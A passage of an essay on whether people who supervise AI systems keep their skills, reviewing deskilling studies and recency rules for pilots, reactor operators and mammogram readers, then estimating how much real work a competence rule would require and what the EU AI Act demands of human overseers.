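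The other study is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
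|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, without it, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse than before. Three of the experienced doctors improved and three got worse, roughly what we would expect by chance.

The experienced doctors already had the skill, so their result is evidence about retention, and it counts against lasting harm. It doesn't flatly contradict the Polish result. The experienced doctors' true rate after the AI was gone could plausibly have been as low as 23 percent, so the study could have missed a decline nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors were also tested after they had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest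 that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both the original warning and this study, which is the main evidence that the harm does not last.

A temporary drop would still matter. If a hospital's AI fails one morning, its doctors have to work that day with the habits they have. The Norwegian study averaged results over months, so it could have missed a short drop.

None of the three studies tested pure supervision. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera, chooses where to look and removes the growths. The studies in Norway and Japan found no clear loss of skill, which is reassuring about people who do the work with a machine's help but is much weaker evidence about a loan officer who only approves a machine's decisions.

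### Learning a skill with AI at hand

Several widely cited experiments on AI users are about learning new skills. In a randomised study for the AI company Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. None of them had known the library beforehand, so the AI group had learned less but had not lost a skill.

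How the engineers used the assistant seems to have mattered. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that those who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug their code scored far lower. The engineers chose how to use it, so the more capable ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. An experiment with high school students avoids that problem because the researchers assigned the kind of help each group received. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got better grades in practice but scored 17 percent lower than other students in an exam without it. Students whose AI tutor gave only hints did not have this loss.

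Yao looked for the same difference in his own study by following 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for ratings. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for its likely effects. A programmer who pastes in an AI's solution should succeed more often on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure.

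Among users who had not reached either of two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly. A difference of one standard deviation in the pattern went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300. Among users who had reached the contests, there was no clear relationship. In one of the two, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, recent entrants who had shifted further towards the pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems, though this could be chance. Yao interprets this to mean that the qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI do their practising and admit those who practise alongside it.

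The evidence for this reading is fragile. Yao calls the contrast between the two groups of users suggestive, because it depends partly on who stopped using the site. The pattern may also reflect something other than AI, since it grew most on hard problems, where AI was least likely to supply a correct first attempt. Yao also uses "erosion" to mean skill that fails to form, so this study too is about acquiring skills.

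An April 2026 preprint in Human-AI Coevolution, an online list of research papers, states its main claim in its title, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Persistence complicates the distinction between acquiring a skill and retaining it. Someone who gives up sooner will score worse on almost any unaided test, even if she knows as much as ever, just as an endoscopist who searches less will find fewer adenomas. A poor score after using AI can therefore reflect less effort as well as lost skill, and an employer would need a different remedy for each.

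### Professionals who already had the skill

A few studies are more relevant to retention because they involve people who were already doing the job. Yao describes a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers, some of whom had AI to help them draft. All of them later did a task without it. The senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not, so using it had apparently not harmed their skill. The junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who had not, but their results were more often either poor or good. The researchers concluded that AI had helped some juniors learn and had taken the place of learning for others. Like the endoscopists, these lawyers used AI to help with their work and did not just approve its output.

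The results from a call centre are also encouraging. When its AI assistant went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned good answers by seeing the AI's, but some of the gain could equally have come from extra months on the job. Either way, the result shows that the workers had learned, but it doesn't show that supervision would maintain what an expert already knew.

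Recruiters fared worse in a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, which Yao also summarises. Those with a high-quality AI tool stopped paying attention, deferred to its recommendations and stopped improving, which is what we would expect from someone with the radiologist's incentives. The study bears more directly on supervision than the coding experiment does, because much of the recruiters' work was evaluating recommendations. But their failure to improve is still evidence about acquiring skills rather than keeping them.

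The clearest case of loss comes from accounting. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of a firm whose accountants lost routine skills because they had relied on automated software for years. It provides evidence about retention over a much longer period than three months. The accountants remained responsible for the work throughout, but that alone did not preserve their ability to do it. A case study of one firm can't show how common this loss is or how fast the skills declined. It is also hard to say whether checking the software's output more carefully would have preserved the accountants' skills.

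### Watching more closely

Supervisors probably get some practice when they disagree with the AI. Yao cites a study in which physicians thought more critically when a system's output conflicted with their own assessment and more superficially when it agreed. But the output can only conflict with an assessment the physician has already made.

Casner and colleagues suggest two ways to maintain the skills their pilots had lost. Pilots could practise navigating and diagnosing faults more often, either in flight or in training, where computer-based simulators might be good enough. Or airlines could get pilots to monitor the automation more actively, though the pilots in the study were already supposed to check the computer's calculations under their procedures. Casner and colleagues are unsure whether people can get better at monitoring, since it is hard to pay attention to a system that seldom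 fails, and they call for research into whether active monitoring preserves skills. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign some pilots to monitor more closely, because comparing pilots who already pay attention with pilots who don't wouldn't show whether closer monitoring helps distractible pilots.

For medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Separate records are sensible whether or not deskilling is real, because a hospital that measures only the combined result could miss a decline in its doctors' own performance. Switching off the AI is less certain to help, because if Budzyń and colleagues are right, the Polish doctors' skills declined even though they regularly worked without it. Time without the AI might help only if doctors use it to rebuild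 the habit of searching, for example by getting prompt feedback on what they missed.

A pilot who calculates the descent point before she looks at the computer's figure has practised the calculation, but she has made a parallel decision, which saves no labour because she does the same work as the computer. Supervision saves labour to the extent that people don't work out the cases themselves, and there is little evidence that they keep their judgement without doing that work.

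## How much real decision-making a competence rule would require

If approving a machine's answers does not maintain people's judgement, a competence rule must leave them some cases to work out themselves. US regulators of aviation, nuclear power and breast screening already require minimum amounts of recent practice. They had to decide how much practice was enough and whether simulator practice counted.

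### What current rules require

Private pilots can keep up their right to fly on instruments without leaving the ground. *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires that within the past six calendar months a pilot has flown six instrument approaches and practised holding and following a course by navigation equipment. As of August 2026, the pilot can do all of this in a simulator or training device. The Illinois researchers had recommended that the FAA accept practice on desktop computers, and the rule now covers approved devices of that kind.

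A pilot who has fallen short of this minimum for more than six months must pass a proficiency check, but can take it in a simulator or flight training device. Pilots who practise in an aircraft can do so in clear weather, wearing a device that limits their view outside. This rule would therefore allow a pilot to go for years without flying in cloud and then carry passengers through it.

The eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. They too can make all of them in a sufficiently advanced simulator, but a qualified person must sit in every crew seat, and the crew must fly the simulator like a real aircraft, without jumping ahead to the next landing. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, who examines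 other pilots. At least one of those takeoffs must include a simulated engine failure.

Pilots who are new to an aircraft type cannot rely on a simulator in this way. Under the eCFR rule on operating experience, they must fly 100 hours in the airline's actual operations within 120 days after their test. The FAA introduced this requirement in 1995 so that pilots would consolidate their knowledge and skills (Federal Register, 1995). An appendix reproduced on the website CustomsMobile lets airlines use the most realistic simulators for all pilot flight training and checking except these 100 hours, a visual inspection of the aircraft, and the line check, in which a check pilot observes a pilot on a normal flight.

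Reactor operators need both live work and simulation. eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* requires an operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. The operator must fill a post that requires a licence and be responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague does not count. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before they return. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, which should give them some of the current knowledge that Bainbridge thought operators need when they take over.

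The standard requalification programme for these operators lists 27 operations and faults. Operators go through twelve every year, including reactor startup and loss of coolant, and the rest every two years. They can use a simulator for any they have not done at the plant. They also take an operating test every year. A plant can replace parts of this programme with training based on an analysis of the job if the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves it.

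Doctors who read mammograms in the United States must have "interpreted or multi-read" at least 960 examinations in the previous 24 months, according to eCFR's *§ 900.12 Quality standards*. That is about nine a week. The rule does not include simulated cases as an alternative. But "multi-read" appears to cover examinations that more than one doctor reads, so a reading can probably count even if it does not decide what happens to the patient.

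| Who must stay in practice | Minimum | Can simulation replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private pilots flying on instruments | Six approaches, holding and course-tracking in six months | Yes, all of it |
| Airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Yes, all of it |
| Airline pilots new to an aircraft type | 100 hours of line flying in 120 days | No |
| Power reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | No, though they can rehearse faults on a simulator |
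| Mammogram readers | 960 examinations in 24 months | The rule provides for no simulated cases |

### Which skills regulators tie to live work

Regulators mostly accept simulation for standard manoeuvres and for emergencies that nobody would stage for real. They require live work from newcomers, from operators who need to know how a particular plant is behaving, and from doctors whose skill is judging images. This is close to the division between procedures and judgement that the evidence on simulators suggests.

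The 100-hour rule is mainly about acquiring skills, since it applies to pilots with "newly acquired knowledge and skills". A co-pilot who has completed the hours does not have to repeat them before becoming captain on the same type of aircraft. The deadline for completing the hours suggests that the FAA also worries about new skills fading. An airline can extend it to 150 days only if the pilot takes refresher training or a check pilot watches a supervised line flight and confirms that the pilot is still proficient.

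Cost and convenience could also explain much of the pattern. Airlines already own good simulators, while a hospital has plenty of real mammograms and would have to build a library of test cases. Most airline pilots fly for a living, so the FAA can allow simulated landings knowing that these pilots will get other practice at work. The landing rule therefore doesn't show that regulators think simulators are enough by themselves. If an AI system did the flying, a regulator could not assume that pilots would get this other practice.

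The FAA sometimes accepts a test in place of recent experience. If pilots have not kept up the actual flights required to use night vision goggles, they can instead pass a proficiency check, which they can take in a simulator. The value of this competence rule depends on whether performance in the simulator predicts performance in the air.

The nuclear rules also address the critics' worry that exercises go out of date. Plants have to test each simulator throughout its working life and correct any mismatches they find. A simulator that licence applicants use for their required control exercises also has to reproduce the plant's most recent load of fuel. These requirements keep the simulator close to the plant, although engineers can correct only the differences they detect.

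### Working out the share

These minimums make it possible to estimate how much real work a competence rule would require if a machine could do all of it. Suppose N people must stay able to do the work and each needs D practice cases a year. Drills can replace a fraction r of those cases, and V real cases arise each year. The share of real cases that people must handle is then

N × D × (1 − r) / V

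For mammography, the legal minimum of 960 examinations in two years gives D = 480. The FDA, which sets the US standards for mammography, puts V at 42,797,141 procedures a year in its *2025 Scorecard Statistics* (2025). That total combines figures that clinics report when they renew their accreditation every three years, so it does not describe any single year exactly, and it leaves out Veterans Affairs clinics.

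For every 1,000 readers who must stay in practice, the share with no drills is

1,000 × 480 × (1 − 0) / 42,797,141 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percent

If drills could replace half the cases (r = 0.5), the share would be about 0.6 percent. The table shows how the share grows with the number of readers. The reader counts are illustrative, and the value of r is an assumption, since the current rule gives no credit for drills.

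| Readers who must stay in practice | Share with no drills (r = 0) | Share if drills replace half (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| 20,000 | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| 40,000 | 44.9% | 22.4% |

Even with 40,000 readers and no drills, an AI system could read more than half of the country's mammograms alone. There would be enough real cases for about 89,000 readers. A small clinic that performed 1,000 examinations a year, however, could give only two readers enough practice unless its readers also read for other clinics or read the same examinations as each other.

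The formula assumes that each real case gives practice to only one person. If two doctors read every examination set aside for people, and each could count it as practice, the shares in the table would halve. The clinics would save no labour, because the doctors would do the same number of readings.

The value of r measures how much real work the drills replace, not how much time people spend on them. Suppose a drill is worth half a real case. A reader who wanted to replace 240 of her 480 real cases a year would need 480 drills, so she would read 720 images a year instead of 480. The machine could handle the 240 cases she gave up, but she would spend more time reading.

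### How many people have to stay able

An employer can reduce the share by having fewer people keep up their skills. If a hospital group had 100 radiologists but needed only ten who could work without the AI, the share would fall by 90%. A competence rule therefore requires very little unless it specifies how many people must stay able to do the work.

One sensible choice is to keep just enough people to take over all the work if the machine fails. If each can handle C cases a year when working full time, the number needed is V / C. Putting this in place of N gives

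(V / C) × D × (1 − r) / V = D × (1 − r) / C

The share of mammograms that people would have to read depends only on the fraction of a full year's work each person needs for practice, because the total number of mammograms cancels out. Suppose a full-time reader could manage 8,000 mammograms a year. The country would need about 5,350 readers. If each read only the legal minimum, together they would have to read 6 percent of all mammograms, or 3 percent if drills replaced half of that minimum.

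The same reasoning gives an estimate for reactor operators. Their minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, which is 11 or 12 percent of the hours in a 40-hour week over the same period. If a machine ran the plant and the owner kept just enough operators to replace it, those operators would have to run the plant about a ninth of the time. This estimate is rough because operators work in teams and also need time for training.

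People may not need to take over all of an AI's work when it fails. Clinics could postpone some routine screening while engineers repaired the AI, so they might need fewer readers. But an airline would need a capable crew on every aircraft already in the air.

### Why rare cases change the answer

The formula treats all cases as equally good practice, but many skills depend on the rare ones. If five mammograms in 1,000 showed cancer, a reader who did the legal minimum of 480 a year would see only two or three cancers in that time. That might be too few to keep her good at spotting tumours, even if 480 mammograms were enough to keep her familiar with healthy images.

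Suppose she needed to see 20 cancers a year. Nobody knows in advance which mammograms show cancer, so the clinic could not send her only those. At 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, she would have to read about 4,000, which would raise the share from 6 percent to 50 percent of a full-time workload of 8,000. If the clinic hid ten old cancer cases among her live work each year, she would need only ten new ones, and the share would fall to about 25 percent.

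These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The amount of real work a competence rule requires can vary severalfold depending on whether people need practice on cases in general or on the difficult ones. Drills save the most real work when they supply the rare cases, which is also what simulators do best.

### When there are not enough real cases

A result above 1 means that people would need more real cases than exist, so even an organisation that stopped using the machine could not keep everyone in practice on real work alone.

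Long-haul airlines can run into this problem because each flight has several pilots but only one landing. Take a fleet of 400 pilots, with four on each flight, and suppose each pilot makes 36 flights a year. Together they make 3,600 flights and 3,600 landings, or nine landings per pilot. The FAA's rule of three every 90 days works out at about twelve a year, so the 400 pilots need 4,800. The result is 4,800 / 3,600, or 1.33. To bring it down to 1, the airline would have to supply at least a quarter of the landings in simulators:

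r = 1 − V / (N × D) = 1 − 3,600 / 4,800 = 0.25

Airlines already do this. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes how relief pilots on international flights routinely renew their landing currency in the simulator. Many domestic pilots had to do the same during the pandemic. The number of flights had fallen faster than the number of pilots who needed landings, so V became too small for a group that normally had plenty of practice.

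The shortage would be much worse if pilots needed more than the legal minimum. The short-haul pilots who flew more accurately in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged about sixteen landings a month. If all 400 pilots in the fleet needed that many, they would need 76,800 landings a year. That is about 21 times the number of real landings available, so simulators would have to supply about 95 percent of the total. The study did not show that pilots need sixteen landings a month.

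An organisation in this position can use more drills, keep fewer people in practice or find more real cases, as the US military does by sending surgeons to civilian trauma centres. If it can do none of these, its people cannot meet the standard, however much authority it gives them.

### Legal minimums are not proven doses

All these calculations take D from the law, but a legal minimum does not measure how much practice people need. When the FDA proposed its rules for mammogram readers in the Federal Register (1996), it acknowledged that there was no national standard or continuing competency test for reading mammograms. Without such a test, regulators could count the images a doctor had read but could not easily check whether that number kept the doctor competent.

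The Illinois trial suggests that meeting the rule is not enough for instrument flying. Fewer than half of the pilots classed as current in the trial passed their first check, though some were unfamiliar with the aircraft.

Regulators also have to set minimums that people can meet. For example, the FAA can relax the 100-hour rule for a new airline that has no pilots with the required hours, even though its pilots need no less practice. Operators of research reactors and other non-power reactors need only four hours of active work a quarter. This may be because their reactors are simpler to run, but 56 hours might also be impossible to complete at a reactor that seldom operates.

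The rules for people who return after a lapse are also fairly lenient. A doctor who has read too few mammograms can resume independent work after reading 240 under supervision, or fewer if that brings the total for the past 24 months to 960. A doctor who had read 900 would need only 60 more. This is reasonable if people relearn quickly, as many of the retention studies found, but the rule does not require the doctor to show that the skill has returned.

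A count of cases is also a poor measure of how much feedback people get on their decisions. US mammography standards partly make up for this. The National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) explains that inspectors check whether each clinic has a system for recording medical outcomes, including what follows a positive result. A doctor can use these records to learn which of her positive results were false alarms, but it is harder for her to learn about a cancer she missed, because the patient may not return until much later or may go to another clinic.

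Regulators could replace these guesses with measurements by randomly assigning experienced readers to different numbers of cases, giving them the same feedback, and testing them on hidden cases after a year or two. This would show how performance varies with the amount of practice, but someone would still have to decide the minimum acceptable performance.

### Does competence become participation?

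Existing rules and the arithmetic suggest that a competence rule would partly be a participation rule, requiring people to make some real decisions, but only for some skills. This is more limited than the conclusion of the numbered argument, which was that an organisation could comply only by letting people make real decisions.

The FAA accepts simulation for all the recent practice it requires in instrument procedures, so r is 1 and the formula gives zero for the amount of real decision-making required. The Illinois trial offers some support for that policy, though a pilot who has practised only standard procedures may still lack judgement about when to abandon a flight.

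Regulators already combine the two kinds of rule for reactor operators, who must pass tests and also spend a minimum time responsible for a real reactor. If an AI system began to run reactors and this minimum stayed in force, the owner could not leave all the work to the AI and still keep its operators' licences active.

Mammography falls between these cases. Radiologists must read real images but apparently don't always have to make the final decision. The formula gives the share of cases people must work through, which may be larger than the share they must decide. If parallel decisions maintain the skill, radiologists could stay in practice by judging 6 percent of mammograms before seeing the AI's answers, while the AI made every real decision.

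Anyone who argues that people must take part in real decisions to stay competent therefore has to show that simulators don't maintain their skills, and that working on real cases without the authority to decide them doesn't either. The second claim is most plausible for skills that depend on choosing an action and seeing its effects, such as running a plant.

A competence rule could become a participation rule for nearly all cases only if the share of cases needed for practice were close to 1. This might happen in a small occupation where everyone had to stay competent and each person needed a lot of real practice. In a large occupation with many routine cases, such as lending, the share would probably be small unless loan officers needed practice on rare kinds of application.

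### A share of cases is not authority

Even when a rule secures people a share of real decisions, they may have little influence over what happens. Imagine a bank that receives 100,000 loan applications a year. Its 50 loan officers must each decide 200 to stay in practice, so people decide 10 percent. If the bank sends the officers applications that average $2,000 and sends the AI those that average $50,000, the officers control less than half of one percent of the money.

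The bank could have good reasons for this. An officer's mistake on a small loan costs less, and regulators make similar choices in aviation. When a co-pilot has fewer than 100 hours on an aircraft type, the eCFR rules generally require the captain to make the takeoffs and landings in poor visibility, on a slippery runway or in a strong crosswind, unless the captain is a check pilot. The co-pilot still gets real work while a more experienced person handles the dangerous part. At the bank, the AI would take that person's role, and the officers might never progress to the larger loans.

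Choosing applications at random would give the officers a fairer share of the large loans, but they would still be applying the bank's lending policy. Whoever decides what income a borrower needs, or which towns the bank will serve, has more influence than an officer who applies those criteria to 200 people. If an AI system set the policy, people could decide a tenth of the applications and still have almost no say in the bank's direction.

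A practice quota would not address the concerns that Kulveit and colleagues raise, because it does not ensure that the institution still depends on people for decisions that matter. The bank would need its officers' decisions only to satisfy the regulator, and it could stop using them once the rule ended without disrupting its business. A rule meant to preserve human influence would have to reserve particular decisions for people, such as whether to change lending policy or suspend the AI, whether or not those decisions gave them useful practice.

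People can also have a lot of authority without getting the practice they need. The members of a board that approves every major policy would not learn from doing so how to assess a borrower. Regulators who want both competence and influence have to choose some decisions because they provide practice and others because they are important.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires competent oversight but sets no minimum amount of practice. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

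Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a number of cases or hours, or a period within which the person must have practised. Nor does either require overseers to show that they can do the work unaided. Regulators might later interpret necessary competence to include regular practice, but an employer reading the text today could reasonably conclude that a training course is enough.

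Unlike a practice quota, the Act requires overseers to have authority. A loan officer overseeing a bank's AI must have the power to reject its decision on a large loan as well as a small one. But it is much easier to give people the right to intervene than to keep them able to use it well. The loan officer could hold that right for ten years without assessing an application herself.

The Act comes closest to a participation rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, an organisation using a high-risk system may act on an identification only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This involves people in every such decision, but if they see the machine's match before they judge it, they are supervising its answer, and two people who have both come to trust the machine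 may approve the same mistake.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit assessment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Regulators could use the time to decide what competence means in each line of work. For a bank, they might specify how many officers must be able to work without the AI, how many applications each must judge before seeing the AI's answer, and what an officer must do after a lapse. Reactor operators already face requirements this specific, but the AI Act leaves employers to choose the numbers.
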